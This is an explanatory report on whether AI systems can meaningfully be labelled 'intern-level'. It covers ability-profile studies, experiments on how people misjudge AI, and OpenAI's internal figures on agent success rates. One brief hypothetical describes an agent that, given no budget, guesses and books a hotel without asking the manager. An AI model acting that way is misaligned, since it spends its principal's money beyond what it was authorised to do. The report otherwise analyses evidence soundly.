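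To test whether the ratings predict success, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor used only a question's ratings, including one for how easy the answer is to guess. Given one question the model had got right and one it had got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% on kinds of task missing from the training data and to 75% on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 69% on new benchmarks.

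On new benchmarks, which are most like a manager's own work, the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the figure fell from 85% to 71%. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the benchmarks had too few questions hard enough for the best models. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the problem is probably worse now.

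These results show that the ratings as a whole are informative. The results are weaker evidence that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities, because six ratings predicted success about as well as all 18.

### What a level means in human terms

ADeLe's levels are meant to be comparable across abilities. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer a question at each level as at the level below. If that were so, a model at level 4 in both attention and knowledge would be equally exceptional in both.

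Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked the rule against people's results on five public sets of tests, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. Each step up cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but hardly changed it for comprehension. Making a question two levels harder would therefore cut that share by a factor of about 290 if it tested attention, but only 26 if it tested knowledge. This means the same level on two abilities can correspond to different rankings among people.

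The corrected figures are uncertain. The test-takers don't represent the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. They tested this method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as older people. On a set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the subgroup's unadjusted results correlated at 0.83.

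Even with accurate figures, an employer would still have to convert a level based on the world's population into a comparison with interns.

### The Cambridge study

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues extended the ADeLe approach to jobs. They estimated the ability profiles of six AI systems, asked employees which abilities their work requires, and combined the profiles with the employees' answers.

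They began with their own list of 18 abilities, chosen because nearly all adults have them and employers therefore never test for them. These include working memory, planning, and object permanence (knowing that things continue to exist when out of sight). GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated about 19,500 items from 22 benchmarks, scoring how much of each ability an item demands from 0 to 5.

The researchers dropped two abilities because the two raters disagreed so much about them. These were prospective memory, which means remembering to do what one had planned, and attention and self-control. A manager who leaves an agent working alone for a day would care about both. The remaining 16 abilities often occurred in the same items, so the researchers merged them into eight.

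Even for the remaining abilities, the ratings are rough. For working memory, the raters differed by almost a full level on average. The researchers used the mean of the two ratings, which balances out the raters' habits but can't show which rater was right.

### When strengths make up for weaknesses

The study's statistical model starts from the margin, which is a system's ability minus the item's demand:

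m = c − D

Here c is the system's estimated ability and D is the demand. A positive margin means the system has more of the ability than the item needs. Abilities that an item doesn't need are ignored.

Most items need several abilities, so the model has to combine their margins into one. The simplest rule takes the average, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. The soft minimum gives more weight to the lowest margins:

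pooled margin = −(1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + e^(−τm₂) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

K is the number of abilities the item needs, and τ determines how much the weakest one matters. As τ approaches 0, the rule turns into the plain average. As τ grows very large, only the lowest margin counts. The chance of success is then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + pooled margin)))

where α is a constant that the six systems share.

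Suppose a manager wants a system to organise a research visit for several people. The task demands level 2 in language and level 4 in planning, and the system has abilities of 5 and 2. Its margins are +3 and −2. If α is 0, the result depends heavily on τ:

| τ | Pooled margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | +0.50 | 62% |
| 0.5 | −0.77 | 32% |
| 1 | −1.31 | 21% |
| 2 | −1.65 | 16% |
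| Very large (weakest ability decides) | −2.00 | 12% |

An intern with abilities of 2.5 in language and 4.5 in planning has a margin of +0.5 in both, so his chance of success is 62% whatever τ is. On the plain average, he and the system are equally good at the task, but with τ at 1 he is about three times as likely as the system to succeed.

The rule also determines which improvements matter. If a new version of the system gained two levels in language, its chance would rise from 62% to 82% on the plain average but stay at 21% with τ at 1. Two more levels in planning would raise that 21% to 66%.

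Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1 based on a simulation, not on evidence from real work. They invented 20 systems with known abilities, simulated their answers, and checked how well the method could recover the abilities from those answers. The worst-recovered ability was recovered more accurately at τ = 1 than at any other setting that they tried. But they generated the simulated answers with the same rule that the method uses, so the test shows only that the method works if the rule is right. They leave it to future work to check whether real tasks follow the rule. Until then, a manager has no good reason to prefer 21% to 62%.

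### The profiles of six systems

The systems were three versions of Google's Gemini and three OpenAI models, all older or smaller than the companies' current best. The table shows the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 73% of the items right, more than any other system.

| Ability | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of six systems |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowing facts) | 6.25 | 5.59 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.02 |
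| Integrating and controlling information | 4.90 | 3.70 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.08 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 4.25 | 1.99 |
| Episodic memory (recalling events) | 2.67 | 3.23 |
| Instrumental reasoning (how actions and objects bring about results) | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Scores varied more between abilities than between systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's clearest lead was in planning, where the next-best system scored only 2.37. Someone comparing the systems on factual knowledge would have seen little difference between most of them.

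These numbers are not levels on the 0-to-5 rubrics. The method can recover the shape of a system's profile, but it sets the overall level only relative to the other systems in the study, so adding a seventh could shift every system's level. The test items were also mostly easy. None demanded level 5 of any of the eight abilities, and almost none demanded level 4 in planning. The research visit in the example would need more planning than nearly all the test items.

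The low scores are also somewhat uncertain, because the three abilities with the lowest averages were the hardest to separate statistically from the others. The method may have attributed some failures to the wrong ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the fewest items right but has by far the highest estimate for object permanence, at 1.58. It may be better at this ability, but the high estimate could also be an artifact of the method.

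Finally, the study tested the models on text, without the tools that agents use at work. Prunty and colleagues note that software that tracks what is happening in the background could in effect supply object permanence.

### What employees said their work requires

To find out what jobs demand, the researchers surveyed people in six fields: warehouses and logistics; manufacturing and repair; data and programming; administration and planning; customer service, marketing and personnel; and hospitality, sales and client care. They kept 410 of 539 responses after quality checks.

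Each employee picked the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and managing people. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by choosing the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. Planning, language and three kinds of memory got the most points for nearly every activity. Jobs differed mostly in the other abilities. Hospitality workers, for example, gave more points to understanding other people's feelings and beliefs.

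The researchers then calculated how suitable each system was for each activity. Their score, on the same scale as the abilities, is a weighted average:

log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

The weights w are the shares of points that employees gave to each ability. The score uses the 16 abilities from before the merger, and each takes the level of its merged group. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, with scores of about 4.1 to 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The ranking hardly changed between activities because employees wanted much the same abilities for each.

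The choice between systems is also fairly robust. When Prunty and colleagues varied how far strengths could offset weaknesses in the score, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities. The ranking would help a company that has already decided to use AI for some activity and is choosing which system to try.

### Importance is not difficulty

A weighted score doesn't show whether to delegate a task at all, because the weights measure how important each ability is, not how much of it the task requires. Suppose that arranging a meeting for three people and arranging a conference for 500 both depend 70% on planning and 30% on language. The system from the earlier example scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 for both. But if the meeting requires level 1 in planning and the conference level 4, the system's planning level of 2 gives it margins of +1 and −2. It could probably arrange the meeting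 but would probably arrange the conference badly.

Some of the results show the same problem. Averaged over the six systems, administration and research scored highest. In customer service, marketing and personnel, however, the highest score went to "tool use", which the questionnaire defines as using physical tools or machines and moving objects by hand. The systems were language models and couldn't handle physical objects, but the scores don't reflect this because the 18 abilities didn't include physical ones.

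Coding ranked only eleventh, below listening and building rapport, although GDPval's graders usually preferred leading models' software development work to people's. One possible reason is that only about 20 employees rated it. Prunty and colleagues suggest a more basic one, that human programmers rely heavily on planning and remembering procedures, while AI systems may write code differently. If so, the abilities people say their work requires will sometimes differ from those an AI system needs to do it.

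The scores are meant to help choose what to pilot, much as an aptitude assessment can help shortlist job candidates but doesn't remove the need for a probationary period. At one company, the 35 employees who took part identified communicating and researching as the clearest opportunities, while problem solving was important but less suited to current systems. A manager there could use these results to decide where to start a trial, but would still need to run it.

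### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a less mathematical approach. Its trial AI Capability Indicators describe five levels in each of nine domains: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Experts place AI systems on these scales by comparing benchmark results and example systems with the descriptions. For instance, a system at level 4 in social interaction can attract a waiter's attention and decide when to interrupt a group.

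A manager can easily use the descriptions to judge whether a task involves anything above a system's level. The descriptions also cover vision and physical work, which the Cambridge study left out. But the published ratings are old, because they are based on systems from the time of GPT-4o. They put ChatGPT at level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction.

A single level can also hide uneven abilities within one domain. ChatGPT and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both got level 2 in social interaction. ChatGPT had a strong memory for past interactions and was better than AIBO at solving social problems, but unlike AIBO, it had no body. The two would hardly be equally useful to a manager who needs help with customer complaints.

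The levels also don't correspond to ranks of employee. Level 4 in language includes knowledge on the scale of the whole web, and level 5 includes learning any language from a small amount of data. No intern has either ability, but most interns are better than GPT-4o at judging when to interrupt a meeting.

### Can a system be "intern-level at planning"?

A profile could support a sentence like this if researchers gave the same rated items to interns. Prunty and colleagues propose profiling human workers in this way but haven't done so, and they don't claim that their levels match fixed shares of the population. ADeLe comes closest for knowledge, where its five levels correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural science means it gets about half of the questions right when they are slightly above undergraduate level. To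 call it "undergraduate-level", we would also have to know how many of those questions undergraduates get right.

If such measurements existed, they would be most useful where a system equalled or beat interns on every ability that a task demands. All its margins would then be at least as high as theirs, so its predicted chance of success would be at least as good for any value of τ. If the system were better at language and worse at planning, the prediction would depend on τ, as it did for the research visit. A manager who knew only that the system was "intern-level at language" could then conclude little about the task as a whole.

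Even a complete set of such comparisons would cover only what a system can do. Prunty and colleagues expect employers to care increasingly about propensities, such as persistence, risk tolerance and reactions to ambiguity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) sets out to measure these. Two systems with identical planning ability could both notice that nobody had given them a budget for the visit. One might ask the manager, while the other might guess and book the hotel.

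## Experiments on how people judge what AI can do

A label like "intern-level" misleads a manager only if she reasons from it instead of testing the system on each new kind of task. Experiments suggest that people use humans as a guide to AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which options GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers may make the same mistake when a model's answers resemble people's, by expecting its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

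### Inferring one answer from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as chemistry, law and logic.

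For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When the two questions seemed related, people often did change it, and in predictable ways. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, a small language model trained on the judgements picked the one that did 81% of the time.

People's inferences could be wrong even when two questions were very similar. Llama-2-70B correctly worked out which position one player held at the end of a football match, which made people more confident that it could do the same for another player. It got the second question wrong, although the two were worded almost identically.

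Vafa and colleagues show how such inferences could make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may give it all her math problems. If they are split equally among the three kinds, a third of its answers will be wrong. She would have given the first model only arithmetic problems, and it would have answered them all correctly.

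To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well the models' answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user who delegates whenever she thinks success is more likely than not. For a user who delegates only when she is 99% sure of success, it scored lowest, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model.

This is weak evidence that a better model leaves cautious users worse off. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model's wrong answers. The scores imply that this trust was a little over 60% for both models and only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4. The number of wrong answers a model gives has little effect on the score, and GPT-4 gives fewer. The researchers also estimated people's trust with a language model they had trained, rather than asking people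 about each of the eight models.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to job labels. Participants saw answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing which came from people and which from AI systems. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. However, the human answers came from only 15 people.

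### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested the assumption that tasks difficult for people are also difficult for AI. They used 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school assessment and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard a question was for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

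The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions. One group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT would answer questions correctly, and another 222 made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a question was 10 percentage points higher, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by 3.2 points. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. They overestimated its performance on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

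Estimates for a person fell by 6.5 points, twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. This difference may be due to participants' belief that ChatGPT was better at mathematics in general, rather than to doubt that it found the same questions hard. Among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of people's ability, estimates for a person fell by only 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

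How hard a question is for people also affected how much participants changed their expectations of ChatGPT after seeing its answer. The study's estimates imply that seeing ChatGPT solve a question that 87% of people fail raised expectations about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 7% fail, and that a failure on an easy question lowered expectations about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. These inferences would be sensible for a schoolchild, but neither the easy failure nor the hard success was especially informative about this version of ChatGPT.

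Human difficulty is sometimes a reasonable guide. The RIDE study found that models' accuracy in mathematics falls as human-rated difficulty rises, so the same expectation would have been roughly right there. But the manager doesn't know in advance which of the two cases her task resembles.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions from a library of checked answers. It sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures of this kind. All the answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For a parent who asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is as useless as advice about baby food brands, but a person would be much more likely to make the first mistake.

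Of the parents who saw the chatbot, Dewey, make stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to it rather than to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw it make more understandable ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so some parents probably rejected a good tool because its mistakes would suggest incompetence in a person. A manager could make the same error if she stops using a system for data analysis because it misread a calendar.

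### The consultant experiment

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues measured how using AI on a task it does badly affects people's work. In a 2023 experiment, they randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. A year later, Mollick, one of the researchers, withdrew his advice to treat AI like an intern.

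About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as suggesting ideas and writing marketing text. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher.

The other consultants analysed a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The notes contained details that changed what the figures seemed to show. About 84% of consultants reached the right answer without AI, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. Across both AI groups, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without AI.

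Because the assignment was random, the difference must come from access to GPT-4 and not from weaker consultants choosing to use it. The consultants were free to ignore the model, so many of those who got the case wrong had probably trusted it when they shouldn't have. Graders also rated the recommendations written with AI more highly whether or not they were correct. A manager would therefore have had trouble telling from the quality of a recommendation that it was wrong.

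The experiment doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks, because the researchers looked for one that GPT-4 would fail. It also doesn't show what current models can do. The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026), but the data are from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a replication with a current model. A current system might well solve the brand case, but the finding about people could still hold if consultants trusted that system on a different task that it gets wrong.

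### METR's trials with software developers

The consultants were working on unfamiliar cases, but METR's first trial with software developers suggests that people don't judge AI any better in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) followed 16 developers working on open-source projects that most had contributed to for years. The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI tools.

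Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The trial is strong evidence that experts can misjudge how much AI has helped them, even after using it. It is much weaker evidence about how useful AI is in general, because the developers knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most people, and they used tools from early 2025. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he kept tasks out of the trial if they felt too important or daunting to do without AI. He also kept out large, open-ended tasks, where AI might have saved more time.

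In August 2025, METR began a second trial, in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results separately for returning and new participants:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so AI may have made no difference or slowed the developers down. METR thinks AI probably saved them more time than these figures suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably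 made more people refuse.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on nine of them and 90% on the tenth, or 18% overall. If she keeps the tenth out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 10%.

The measured times are also hard to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown since the first trial. It is considering assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but might make even more of them refuse to take part.

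Both trials measure how AI affects a developer who can choose when to use it. An agent that could complete a task alone might still slow down a user who interrupts it, and an agent that would fail alone might give an expert a useful start. So we can't infer from a 19% slowdown or an 18% saving how AI compares with a developer.

People also overestimate how much AI speeds up much shorter tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI to save them about 69 seconds per task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no measurable difference on easy ones. Participants expected AI to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, but expected help from a highly intelligent person to speed up only five. They seem to have allowed for the time needed to explain a task to a person but not for the time needed to write a prompt and read the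 answer.

### Whether experience corrects expectations

Dreyfuss and Raux give a theoretical reason why people might keep relying on the human pattern even after seeing many of a system's successes and failures. Suppose a firm assumes that anyone who is better at hard tasks must also be better at easy ones. When it sees AI beat people at the hard tasks, it gives AI the easy ones too. In their model, a firm that fully believes this ends up using AI for everything or nothing, even if dividing the work would be more profitable.

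In one experiment, participants delegated 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to a person.

The researchers also varied how they presented the AI. One group used "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and seemed to type its answers. The other group used a "black box" that the instructions described without any human references. After the 60 problems, 34% of the Morgan group delegated everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

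Giving the AI everything was a fairly small mistake, lowering the expected score from 14.4 correct answers out of 20 to 13.2. The groups were also small, with 59 and 58 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box presentation also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but it didn't lead more of them to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realised which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample.

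A job title might have the same effect as Morgan's name and logo, but the experiment didn't test one. It suggests that a manager would judge an AI system more accurately if she thought of it as a tool with a record on particular tasks. Even so, more than half of the Morgan group learned to divide the work correctly. They had unusually good conditions for learning, because they got instant results and a coloured border on every problem showed its type. A manager who delegates a market analysis may not find out for months whether it was right, and she has no such marker to show which of her earlier tasks it resembles.

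Other evidence suggests that experience alone often isn't enough to make people's judgments accurate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary. After finishing their tasks, the developers in METR's study still believed that AI had saved them time. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study by Robin Welsch and colleagues in which 246 people used AI to solve 20 problems from a law school admission test. They overestimated their scores, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

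General instruction didn't help the consultants either. Those who received an introduction to GPT-4 did worse on the brand case than those who didn't, possibly because it taught them to use the model more fully without showing them that it would fail on this kind of problem. More specific warnings might work better. Morris and colleagues suggest giving users a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses and comparing it with the one users perceive, but they haven't tested whether this improves people's decisions.

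A manager can create some of the conditions that helped people learn in the delegation experiment. Before each task, she could write down its type and how likely she thinks the system is to succeed, then record the result once she has checked it. If she keeps separate totals for each type, a run of good charts won't raise her confidence in the system's literature reviews. She would also need to try the system occasionally on work she normally gives an intern, or she won't notice when a new version has become good at that work.

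## What company records of delegated research show

A manager who logs which tasks an AI system completes learns about only a few kinds of work. AI companies can collect far more of these records, because their researchers delegate work to agents throughout the day. OpenAI relied on its own records when it announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, and published more detailed figures in November. Unlike benchmark scores, these figures describe work that people wanted done. But they come from a company that sells the agents, and its researchers decided which tasks to hand over.

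### How OpenAI judged success

For its September report, OpenAI examined tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents between January and July. It grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build its infrastructure.)

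More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60 out of 100 such tasks, they completed fewer than 30 without human intervention. These unassisted successes are the ones that matter to a manager who wants to hand over a task and come back when it is finished.

An intern doing a day's research would probably need some advice too, so the finding is compatible with OpenAI's phrase "under human direction". An intervention can be anything from a one-line answer to an hour of debugging, and a researcher may also step in because she has changed her mind. OpenAI didn't report how often its researchers step in when human interns do similar work, so we can't tell whether the agents need more or less supervision than an intern.

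The classifier adds some uncertainty because OpenAI didn't say how often it agrees with the researchers who set the tasks. AI judges can greatly overrate work, as the Center for AI Safety's did with freelance projects. Some mistakes are also found only later. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A classifier that looked only at the finished session could have counted all of them as successes.

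OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. The unclear tasks are probably the hardest to check, such as explaining a surprising result, and a manager has most reason to worry about those.

### Success without help

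In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with estimates of unassisted success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A research manager who knew only that agents were "intern-level" would have no reason to expect this difference.

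The difference may not be specific to AI, however. A human intern could also learn to watch a training run fairly quickly, while specialist engineers usually handle serving code. OpenAI would need results for people on the same two kinds of task to show that the agents' abilities are uneven in a way that people's are not.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but that 75% includes tasks that agents completed after a researcher stepped in. A manager who would have reviewed an intern's code halfway through anyway should count many of those tasks as useful work.

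### Tasks that take a few days

OpenAI's definition of a research intern mentions tasks of a few days, but the longest tasks discussed in the text of the September report take four to eight hours, at most one working day. The report's charts omit any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so multi-day tasks may have been too rare to appear. Press accounts of the November figures also mention no tasks longer than eight hours.

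The October figures allow a rough guess about longer tasks. The odds of unassisted success fell by about 37% when task length doubled. If that rate held, agents would complete, unassisted, about 25% of tasks that take 8 to 16 hours and 18% of those that take 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days. This estimate deserves little confidence because it rests on two data points, and researchers may delegate only the most suitable of their long tasks.

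Even an 18% success rate could be useful. By the GDPval paper's formula, a researcher who delegates a three-day task and redoes it herself after a failure would save time on average if checking the result took her less than about four hours. She might be able to check a program with good tests that quickly, but checking a new explanation of why a model behaves oddly could easily take longer.

OpenAI's agents can probably complete some tasks that take a researcher a few days. Some outside evidence comes from METR's November results, which reportedly put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, though METR's tasks are cleaner than most real research. OpenAI's published figures don't show how often its agents complete tasks of this length.

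### How researchers' choices affect the rates

OpenAI's rates describe only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents completed 46% of those alone, the agents would have done 23% of all such tasks. The tasks they kept might include work agents would do well, but probably also include many they kept because they expected an agent to fail.

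The rates can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring (79% success) and serving code (25% success). If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers raise its share to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57%. That gain is about as large as the ones OpenAI measured between March and October.

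According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. The September report contains some evidence that they did. When OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of work, monitoring runs was one of the categories that had grown notably since January. But agents were also writing more research and infrastructure code, which would have had the opposite effect on the figures if that code was harder.

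Better models very likely explain part of the rise. In the invented example, researchers had to triple monitoring's share of the work to produce a gain of this size. METR's tests, in which company researchers don't choose the tasks, also show large improvements over the year. The figures could understate the progress if researchers came to trust agents with harder work within each time band.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by giving October's agents the tasks from March, with the files as they were in March. This test would still leave out the tasks that people keep for themselves. To include them, a company could pick some at random and give them to an agent as well. A manager can do this on a small scale, and she has more reason to do it than OpenAI's researchers. They have had months to learn which tasks suit an agent and how to explain them, so she should expect a lower success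 rate than theirs when she starts.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays measures

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so a single agent running around the clock adds three a day, regardless of how many experiments it finishes.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as agents doing three days' work for every one that researchers do. eWeek was more careful, noting that the number may sound like extra researchers. OpenAI later repeated the figure in a post about what customers can gain from AI, where readers are even more likely to mistake it for a measure of output.

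Running time can rise or fall without any change in output. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the 3.1 figure would drop to 1.55, and the researchers would be better off. Because agents work much faster than people, a productive agent-workday may be worth more than a researcher's day, while an unproductive one is worth nothing. It would also make no sense to divide by three to find how many agents equal one person.

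The investor Tomasz Tunguz compares the agents to factory machines with a high defect rate. He says researchers still run them all night because they fear falling behind their peers and their employer pays the bill. This is a plausible reason for running time to grow faster than useful results. But he goes too far in taking the interventions to mean that more than half of all runs were defective. OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks of four to eight hours, and many of the interventions may have been quick answers to reasonable questions.

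By the November report, running time had reached an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes notes that a shift to more expensive models may account for some of the increase. At the October rate, an employer paying those prices would spend about $50,000 on agents for one researcher over 21 working days. Even if an agent did a task better than an intern, the employer might well find it too expensive.

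### Planning and research judgement

OpenAI classified its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents wrote. Share of text is a crude measure, because a decision to cancel a project fits into one sentence and the code for an experiment may fill thousands of lines. An agent could greatly influence a project's direction while writing very little about it.

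According to The Rundown AI, staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

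Weak judgement would be normal in an intern, and it is a reason to have a person choose the experiments. But it doesn't refute a claim about "well-defined research tasks", because somebody else has already made most of the important judgements by the time a task is well defined.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. For a team of ten, that means choosing six people with agents over ten without. If output were proportional to headcount, each of the six would have to be about 67% more productive with agents to match the output of ten.

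The trade was hypothetical, and the answers concern all of a team's agents together. They show that the respondents valued the agents highly, but not that an agent could do the job of any of the four people who would leave. An accountant might rather give up an assistant than her spreadsheet software, but that wouldn't mean the software works at the level of an assistant.

### Whether OpenAI met its goal

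OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged whether it had succeeded. AInauten, an AI news site, welcomes the publication of the data but points out that OpenAI reported it itself and sells agents, and that more experiments are not evidence of better results. Gear Live (2026) similarly objects that "a bigger token bill is not a discovery". The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI had no controlled comparison.

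The wording of the goal also changed. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the roadmap in 2025, he described an intern-level system as one capable of "significantly accelerating researchers’ work through massive computation". The September 2026 definition requires only that the system can carry out well-defined tasks. An agent could do that without speeding up research much, for example if researchers spent the time they saved on writing briefs and checking results.

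Whether agents accelerate research is harder to establish. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its activity figures suggest, because work that agents can't do will become the bottleneck. Even so, it says many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

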